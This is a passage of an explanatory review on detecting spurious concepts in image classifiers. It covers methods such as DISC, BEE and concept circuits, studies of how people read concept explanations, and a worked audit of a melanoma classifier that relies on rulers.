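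Saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it. TCAV was less prone to this error.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

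| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and few engineers would withdraw a network on that basis.

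One remedy is to let software propose the concepts. The ACE method cuts pictures into segments and treats clusters of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Concepts with an unstable influence

Another approach is to test a long list of concepts and look for suspicious behaviour. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, look for concepts whose influence on a class varies between parts of the training data. Their method, DISC, works as follows:

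1. Build a concept bank. The researchers listed 224 concepts, such as "bed", "stripes" and "forest", and generated 200 pictures of each with a text-to-image model.
2. Train an ordinary network and use its activations and predictions to divide each class into two or three clusters. Combine one cluster from each class to form an "environment".
3. Compute a concept vector for each concept. For each environment, calculate how strongly training on that environment alone would push a class's final-layer weights along the vector.
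4. Calculate the variance of this push across the environments. This is the concept's sensitivity.
5. Blend pictures of sensitive concepts into training pictures from other classes without changing their labels. If "bed" is sensitive for cats, for example, blend beds into pictures of dogs.
6. Train on the blended pictures, then return to step 3.

For concept i, the sensitivity is

S_i = Var_j[(v_i · M_jᵀ)_y]

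Here v_i is the concept vector, M_j contains the gradients of the final-layer weights in environment j, and y is the class most strongly associated with the concept. Suppose that beds appear in 80% of the cat pictures in one environment and 10% in another, and that the push equals this share. The two values are 0.8 and 0.1, so their variance is 0.35², or about 0.12. If cats' ears are visible in 90% of the cat pictures in both environments, the variance for ears is zero.

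The table compares DISC with ordinary training, the best competing method in the paper, and a version of DISC that blends in randomly chosen concepts. The first three rows give worst-group accuracy and the last gives AUC.

| Data | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Random concepts | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 62.1% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
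| Satellite photographs | 32.3% | 35.7% | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| Skin lesions | 36.4% | 45.5% | 49.3% | 55.1% |

Comparing DISC with its random version helps to show how much the discovery step contributes. Choosing the right concepts accounts for about 9 of the 11 points that DISC gains over ordinary training on cats and dogs, but fewer than 3 of 25 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which requires group labels. On satellite photographs, DISC's lead over the best competing method is well within the reported uncertainty, and its AUC on skin lesions is only slightly better than guessing.

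The concept bank doesn't need to contain the exact spurious concept. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, the top concepts for landbirds became "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On skin lesions, the top concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which the researchers matched to gel bubbles, rulers and ink. But they already knew the pictures contained these artefacts. Someone who didn't might have taken "dotted" for a pattern in the lesion itself, since dermatologists look for dots when they diagnose melanoma.

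### Rare features can be unstable too

A legitimate feature can also have a high sensitivity if it is visible in only some pictures. Suppose webbed feet are visible in 80% of photographs of waterbirds standing on the shore but in only 10% of photographs of waterbirds swimming. If the clustering separates standing birds from swimming ones, webbed feet get a sensitivity of 0.12, the same as beds. DISC would then blend webbed feet into pictures of landbirds and teach the network to ignore a useful feature. This would be most harmful for waterbirds on land, because the network can't rely on water in those pictures either.

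More generally, suppose a concept adds b to the push in each picture where it appears, and it appears in a share p_j of the pictures in environment j. Its sensitivity is then b² Var(p_j), whether or not the concept is a valid reason for the label. A diagnostic sign that occurs only in a rare form of a disease could therefore look spurious.

Wu and colleagues prove that DISC makes fewer errors than ordinary training after a shift, but their proof assumes that legitimate concepts have the same distribution in every environment, so it does not cover the webbed feet example. The proof also assumes that the presence of every spurious concept varies between environments by at least a fixed amount. A watermark on a random half of the cat pictures would violate this assumption, because its share would be about the same in every environment.

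An analyst could instead check whether a concept predicts the same label wherever it appears. Webbed feet indicate a waterbird both on the shore and on a lake, while a bed might indicate a cat in one home and a dog in another. But the check can only expose the bed if the data includes pictures of dogs on beds. In the training data for the cats-and-dogs test, cats appeared with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. A bed therefore predicted "cat" as reliably as webbed feet would predict "waterbird", and only knowledge from outside the data could show that the bed was a spurious cue.

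For some datasets, the researchers supplied part of this knowledge when they chose the categories of concepts. For Waterbirds they used only colours, textures and natural surroundings, so DISC could not mark "beak" as spurious. The test on cats and dogs was harder because it used the whole concept bank, including "ear" and "paw".

### Reading the classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for spurious concepts in a classifier's weights. For images, their method, BEE, uses CLIP, which represents images and words as points in the same space. BEE trains a linear classifier whose weights for each class start at the point for the class's name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move towards anything that helps to recognise fire trucks in the data, which may include "firemen".

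To get a list of candidates, BEE captions the training pictures and extracts key phrases. A language model and a dictionary then remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. BEE ranks the remaining phrases for class k by

s = w_k · M(c) − min_k′ [w_k′ · M(c)]

where w_k is the trained weight vector for the class and M(c) is the point for phrase c. Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 to those for the least similar class. Its score is 0.25. If the corresponding figures for "street" are 0.28 and 0.20, its score is only 0.08. BEE flags the phrases at the top of the ranking, before the scores level off.

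The score depends on the final weights rather than on how far training moved them. "Firemen" and "fire truck" are probably close together in CLIP's space before any training, so a high score may partly reflect CLIP's own training data. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate this influence from that of the new data. They attribute most of the effect to the new data because the same concepts also misled networks trained without CLIP.

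In one test, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all the pictures without firemen but in only 5.3% of those with them. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although they contained no truck. An ordinary network, ResNet-50, recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the pictures with firemen.

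This is good evidence that firemen can trigger the wrong label, and BEE found the concept without using misclassified pictures. However, the main test covers only three pairings and has no comparison such as nurses next to a peafowl, so some of the drop in recognition could come from adding a second prominent subject. In another pairing, of a dog with shrimp, the classifier labeled 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster". It has no class for shrimp, so this may have been the closest available label for the food.

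BEE also found a less obvious cue, which nobody had planted, in medical notes about chest X-rays. It flagged the phrase "chest examination" as a sign that the examination had found nothing wrong. Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of normal notes that the classifier identified correctly by only 2.1%, and lowered the share for abnormal notes by only 2.2%.

The flagged concepts can also guide training when the data contain no exceptions. Păduraru and colleagues removed the rare groups from three datasets and added a penalty that keeps every class's weights equally similar to each flagged concept. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 46.6% when they used random unrelated concepts. On the other two datasets, it rose from 18.6% to 31.3% for online comments but hardly changed for blond hair.

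BEE still assumes that the captions mention the spurious concept and that CLIP represents it well. It also relies on the language model to decide which phrases belong to a class. On Waterbirds, "swimming" remained on the list of spurious concepts for waterbirds. That may be right for these composites, where the captioning model probably inferred swimming from the pasted water, but in ordinary photographs swimming is a sensible reason to predict "waterbird".

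### A strong influence but rare co-occurrence

Without starting from a list of words, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a sparse dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate part of the computation in a vision transformer. It represents activations with about 35 active features out of 6,144, and uses the features from each layer to help reconstruct the outputs of later layers. The dictionary's weights show how strongly one feature tends to activate another, whatever the input. The researchers call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

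One search for spurious concepts starts with a feature that strongly raises the network's score for "hummingbird". It then counts how often each earlier feature is active together with that feature in hummingbird pictures from three datasets. An earlier feature is suspicious if it is strongly linked to the hummingbird feature but rarely active with it. The search flagged "bird feeder" for hummingbirds and "graffiti" for freight cars.

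Both findings match those of an earlier study, but two examples can't show how often the method is wrong. Chen and colleagues explain that two features that rarely occur together can have a strong link because their directions interfere. When they validated their circuits, they therefore multiplied each link by how often the two features were active together. Removing the ten features with the strongest weighted links cut CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while choosing the ten by unweighted links cut it only to 48%. Interference is a reason to expect false alarms in the search for spurious concepts, because the search concentrates on rare combinations, where accidental links are most likely.

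Rare but legitimate features can cause false alarms here too. Only male ruby-throated hummingbirds have red throats, so a feature for red throats could have a strong influence yet be absent from many pictures of the species. The method can also miss a common shortcut. If nearly all the available pictures of waterbirds show water, "water" has a strong influence and often co-occurs with the class, so the method would classify it as causal. Combining several datasets helps only if some of them break this correlation.

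In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used concept circuits to correct a CLIP classifier on Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for an older method in which users choose the concepts to remove. But the researchers needed training pictures sorted by background, so someone had already named the group. They report results only for birds on land, so it is unclear how the correction affected landbirds on water.

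### Curated pictures and discovered regions

Another way to reduce the work is to label groups automatically once someone suspects a problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues do this with about 100 generated pictures in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*. For Waterbirds, they fit a concept vector using 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, and infer each training picture's background from its similarity to this vector. They then train with Group DRO on the inferred groups.

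With Yang and colleagues' method, worst-group accuracy was up to 12.6 points higher on Waterbirds and 33.1 points higher on celebrity pictures than with methods that use no group labels. The validation pictures didn't need group labels either. But the user must know what to generate. Yang and colleagues asked for bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes because they knew these were the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

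*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that works without named groups or concepts. CoBalT learns to divide pictures into regions and clusters similar regions from different pictures. Each cluster serves as a concept. CoBalT then trains a classifier on pictures drawn evenly from the clusters, favouring the rarer classes within each one.

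At its default setting, the sampling formula goes beyond balancing the classes in a cluster and favors the smaller one, because each class's chance of selection is inversely proportional to its size. Suppose one cluster contained exactly the Waterbirds training pictures with water, 1,057 of waterbirds and 184 of landbirds. Landbirds would then make up 85% of the pictures drawn from it. The overall effect is harder to predict because each picture belongs to several clusters.

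Arefin and colleagues report that CoBalT achieves a 3% improvement on Waterbirds over earlier methods that don't use group labels. Its clusters have no names, so it can correct a classifier without revealing what was wrong. To find out, a person has to look through the pictures in each cluster. The method is also best suited to concepts that occupy a region of the picture, so it could easily miss a blur or a colour cast. Arefin and colleagues also describe group information as crucial for choosing between versions of a model, so that choice is difficult if nobody knows the groups.

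### A test for unexpected groups

Most of this evidence comes from spurious concepts that the researchers already knew about. A better test would involve two independent teams. The first team might train 60 networks, of which 20 rely on a planted signal, 20 on a legitimate but rare feature, and 20 on neither. The team would confirm what each network relies on by adding or removing each feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Some of the signals should have no particular location, like the blur.

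The second team would fix its concept bank and settings before receiving the networks, then submit its three most suspicious concepts for each one. People who didn't know which signal belonged to which network would decide whether a name such as "dotted" fairly described the signal. The results should include false alarms on the clean networks and on those with rare features, because a method that flags everything will also find the planted signals.

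Random guessing is too easy a standard to beat. Three random choices from a bank of 224 concepts would include a given concept only 1.3% of the time, but someone who had never seen the network could easily guess "bird feeder" for a hummingbird. So before the test, other people or a language model should list likely shortcuts for each class from its name alone. Only confirmed findings missing from these lists would count as unexpected. "Firemen" would probably be on the list for fire trucks, but "chest examination" might not be on any list.

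Planted signals cover only what the first team thought to plant. A further test could use networks trained on ordinary data and add each of 50 flagged concepts and 50 equally common unflagged ones to a set of pictures. If the flagged concepts changed the predictions much more often, the method would have found concepts the networks rely on. Someone who knows the subject would then have to judge which of these are legitimate, since a legitimate concept such as webbed feet would also change the predictions.

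Finally, testing the network on new photographs should show whether it fails on the groups the method identified. A hummingbird classifier that relies on feeders should do worse on hummingbirds away from feeders and mistake more sparrows for hummingbirds when the sparrows are on feeders.

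## What a practitioner may conclude

Suppose a company offers a hospital a skin-lesion classifier with a concept explanation. The hospital has to decide whether to approve the model, and may later want to correct it or to advise patients and health officials based on the explanation. The hospital could raise a false alarm about a concept that the model doesn't use or that is a good reason for the diagnosis, or it could miss a spurious concept.

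| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the model | Patients lose or wait for a useful tool | The model keeps making avoidable errors on one group |
| Correcting the model | Retraining removes a useful sign | The shortcut stays, and staff may trust the "corrected" model more |
| Advising people | Doctors ignore a real warning sign | People act on something that only marks a group |

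When a hospital is deciding whether to approve a model, a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, because the hospital can check the suspicion before it rejects the model. If a miss would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real shortcut is above 10%. Correcting a model requires stronger evidence, because deleting a concept can badly damage the model. A reviewer can often see that a concept is irrelevant, as Enouen and Galhotra asked their students to do, but she also needs to test whether the model relies on it.

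Advice on how to change an outcome requires evidence about its causes, which no explanation of a model can provide. For example, a classifier might predict melanoma from the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions, even though removing the rulers would not prevent the disease.

A method's developers should report both the shortcuts it misses and the false alarms it raises. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) does so for five spurious correlations planted in sound recordings. The classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these, described the fourth too vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate how often the method would miss one.

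### What people can read from an explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 people recruited online could use concept explanations. Participants ticked the listed concepts they saw in photographs. The researchers used these ticks to score four kinds of scene, and counted the highest-scoring one as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw only example photographs of each scene.

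| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The study used only photographs for which the correct concept labels gave the network's answer, so anyone who ticked exactly the right concepts would have scored 100%. People therefore scored lower because they made mistakes about what was in the picture. The lead over example photographs is at most five points, which could easily be chance with roughly 30 people per version and standard deviations above 20 points.

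A reader also has to recognise when a feature is a bad reason for a decision. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people a simulated AI's decisions about whether someone near a railway was in danger. Five more pictures showed which features the AI had used. If all five had the same background as the original, the background had influenced the decision. A training video had warned participants that too much similarity between the pictures casts doubt on an AI's robustness.

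Participants still rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). For a relevant feature, the person's distance from the tracks, the ratings were 60.1 when it stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 showed little preference. By contrast, in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected a faulty network. One likely reason is that the TCAV results listed the spurious signal by name, whereas Müller and Klausing's participants had to infer it from repetition. An explanation should therefore name the suspected group.

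Both of these studies of concept explanations tested lay people. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model. Each diagnosed ten pictures, seven of which the model had classified correctly, and could change the concept values to see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Participants agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they changed nothing, and with its original answer 65.6% of the time when they changed a concept.

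Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped people to trust the model appropriately. But participants may already have doubted the model in the cases where they changed concepts. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Overall, participants agreed with the model's original answer in 77.5% of cases and were right in 78.3%. Since there were two possible diagnoses, this implies that they accepted about half of the model's wrong answers and rejected about a tenth of its right ones.

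A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a modest benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures with a model's prediction alone, and then again with an explanation based on established signs of melanoma. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists but fell for 20. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

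The explainable model was no more robust than an ordinary network. Its balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on internal test images to 76.9% on external ones, where the ordinary network reached 77.1%.

Neither study asked the experts whether the model was fit for use, and a doctor can diagnose better with a model's help without noticing that it relies on rulers. Her confidence is also a poor guide. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), an assistant with explanations based on clinical measurements significantly raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that high confidence scores from an AI made the 28 healthcare professionals in the study rely on it too much, which reduced their accuracy.

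### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Even a careful reader will draw wrong conclusions if an explanation describes the model poorly for her patients. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this problem for explanations that use a simple model to imitate a more complex one. The fidelity of such an explanation is the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer.

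The largest gap in fidelity came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each case. For a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 21.4 points below average. Gaps that large were rare, and in six of the eight tests of LIME, the worst group was at most two points below average.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that an explanation can hide discrimination when its errors differ between groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and its explanation implies approval rates of 52% and 48%. The explanation is 8 points too low for men and 8 points too high for women, so the gap looks like 4 points instead of 20. This 16-point understatement equals the difference between the two groups' average errors (−8 and +8 points).

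Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the explanation did not reliably close the gaps in fidelity between them, and the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. In a simulated admissions office, larger gaps led to less equal decisions, although the simulation's assumptions about human behaviour came from a study of a different task.

These experiments used tables of personal data, so their figures don't carry over to concept explanations of images, but an analyst can make the same check. For example, if a bottleneck identifies "irregular border" correctly on 92% of pictures of light skin and 74% of pictures of dark skin, and 90% of the pictures show light skin, its average accuracy is 90.2%. That average would hide the 26% error rate on dark skin. *ReCAP* (2026) adds that a concept predictor that is reliable on average can still be wrong about a particular image,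 for instance because of poor image quality, even when the diagnosis is right.

Equal concept scores don't establish that an explanation is fair either. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that observational data cannot show whether an explanation is fair without causal assumptions, and that all groups must also be able to understand and act on the explanation.

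### An audit at a second hospital

In a hypothetical case, hospital A has trained a melanoma classifier that hospital B wants to use. Doctors at A usually photograph worrying lesions beside a ruler, while doctors at B use rulers for all sorts of lesions. At A, the explanation gives "irregular border" a high score, but an auditor suspects that much of this score is due to the rulers.

She first counts how often the concept and the group occur together. The labels must mean the same thing at both hospitals, and *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) describes a need to harmonise concept labels across dermatology datasets. She therefore asks the same dermatologists to label pictures from A and B, and selects 200 with irregular borders and 200 with regular borders from each hospital.

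She then computes the concept score on all the pictures, within each group, and on a rebalanced set. The score here is the derivative along the difference-of-means vector, as in the earlier linear example. The network's output rises by 0.2 for an irregular border and by 1 for a ruler.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers among irregular borders | 150 of 200 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
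| Rulers among regular borders | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Border score, all pictures | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Border score, only pictures with rulers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Border score, only pictures without rulers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Border score, rebalanced | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At A, the overall score is 0.2 + 1 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.80. Rebalancing weights the pictures so that rulers are equally common with both kinds of border. Each of A's 30 pictures with a ruler and a regular border then counts three times. In a real audit, the scores would vary by chance, so the practitioner should report an interval for each.

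The scores suggest that the network relies on rulers, but she needs an intervention to confirm it. She takes 100 pictures of benign lesions with rulers and digitally replaces each ruler with skin. The network classifies 40 of the originals as melanoma, but only 8 of the edited versions. As a control, she erases and repaints an equally large strip of plain skin in the originals, and the network still classifies 39 as melanoma.

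Finally, she measures accuracy on 2,000 consecutive lesions at B. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, melanomas make up 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess in practice but 30–50% of most test sets. Her sample contains 80 melanomas, or 4%.

| Group at hospital B | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 22 of 24 | 92% | 74–98% |
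| Melanoma, no ruler | 34 of 56 | 61% | 48–72% |
| Benign, ruler | 288 of 480 | 60% | 56–64% |
| Benign, no ruler | 1,368 of 1,440 | 95% | 94–96% |

Average accuracy is 85.6% and worst-group accuracy is 60%. Suppose the network's accuracy within each group is the same at hospital A, where the test set has 400 melanomas (85% with rulers) and 600 benign lesions (10% with rulers). Its average accuracy there is 89.7%. From hospital A to the other hospital, average accuracy falls by only about four points, but the share of melanomas that the network detects falls from 87% to 70%.

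Worst-group accuracy alone would also mislead her. Accuracy is lowest for benign lesions with rulers, where errors lead to unnecessary biopsies. It is almost as low for melanomas without rulers, but there each error is a missed cancer.

### What each result allows

| Result | What the auditor may conclude | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores differ between hospitals, but scores within groups agree | The mix of pictures explains the difference | Stop using the overall score |
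| Scores within groups differ between hospitals | Something else differs too, such as the camera or skin tone | Look for another group and report the scores separately |
| Removing the ruler changes predictions, but the control edit doesn't | The network relies on rulers in these pictures | Ask for a correction and repeat the audit |
| Removing the ruler changes almost nothing, with a narrow interval | Any reliance on rulers is small in these pictures | Turn to other suspects |
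| Accuracy is acceptable in every group, with narrow intervals | The network works for these groups at this hospital | Approve it for this use and keep checking |

In the example, hospital B should not approve the classifier. Banning rulers would probably prevent many unnecessary biopsies, but the network already misses 39% of the melanomas photographed without a ruler, and under a ban every melanoma would be photographed that way. The developers need to retrain the network and test it on new pictures from B.

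The audit's low border score means that this network makes little use of borders, which dermatologists may still have good reason to examine. The hospital therefore can't use the audit to justify telling patients that irregular borders don't matter.

### What to publish and how to handle small groups

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the classifier in the example, a useful report would contain:

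- the source of the audit set and the number of pictures for each combination of concept and group
- the scores within groups, with intervals, and the accuracy of the concept labels in each group
- the edited pictures, the controls and the changes in prediction
- the accuracy for each group and the mix of groups in the test set
- all the concepts and groups tested, including those with no effect, and any groups left untested

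The auditor should also include in the report a prediction that could fail, such as that removing rulers at a third hospital will at least halve the number of benign lesions that the network classifies as melanoma. For everyday users, a short summary is better than the full list. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

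Accuracy is hard to estimate precisely in a small group. To estimate an accuracy near 60% to within five points, the auditor needs about 370 pictures from the group. At hospital B, 2,000 consecutive lesions yielded 56 melanomas without rulers, so she would need more than 13,000 lesions. Searching the hospital's records for confirmed melanomas is much quicker, but it works only if they resemble the ones doctors see now. Selecting extra melanomas changes the average accuracy but not the accuracy within the group.

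If she has few pictures of melanomas with rulers, she can also add rulers to pictures of other melanomas and test whether the predictions change. She can't do this for a group defined by age or ancestry. Pooling pictures from both hospitals is reasonable only if there is evidence that the network performs similarly on that group at both.

An auditor shouldn't merge a small group into a larger one to get a narrower interval. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study of benign lesions on the hands and feet of Black patients. With the threshold set to catch 95% of cancers, the AI correctly cleared at most 4.3% of these lesions. An average over all benign lesions could easily hide this failure. If the auditor can't find enough pictures of a group, she should report it as untested, and the hospital should have doctors diagnose those patients without the model.
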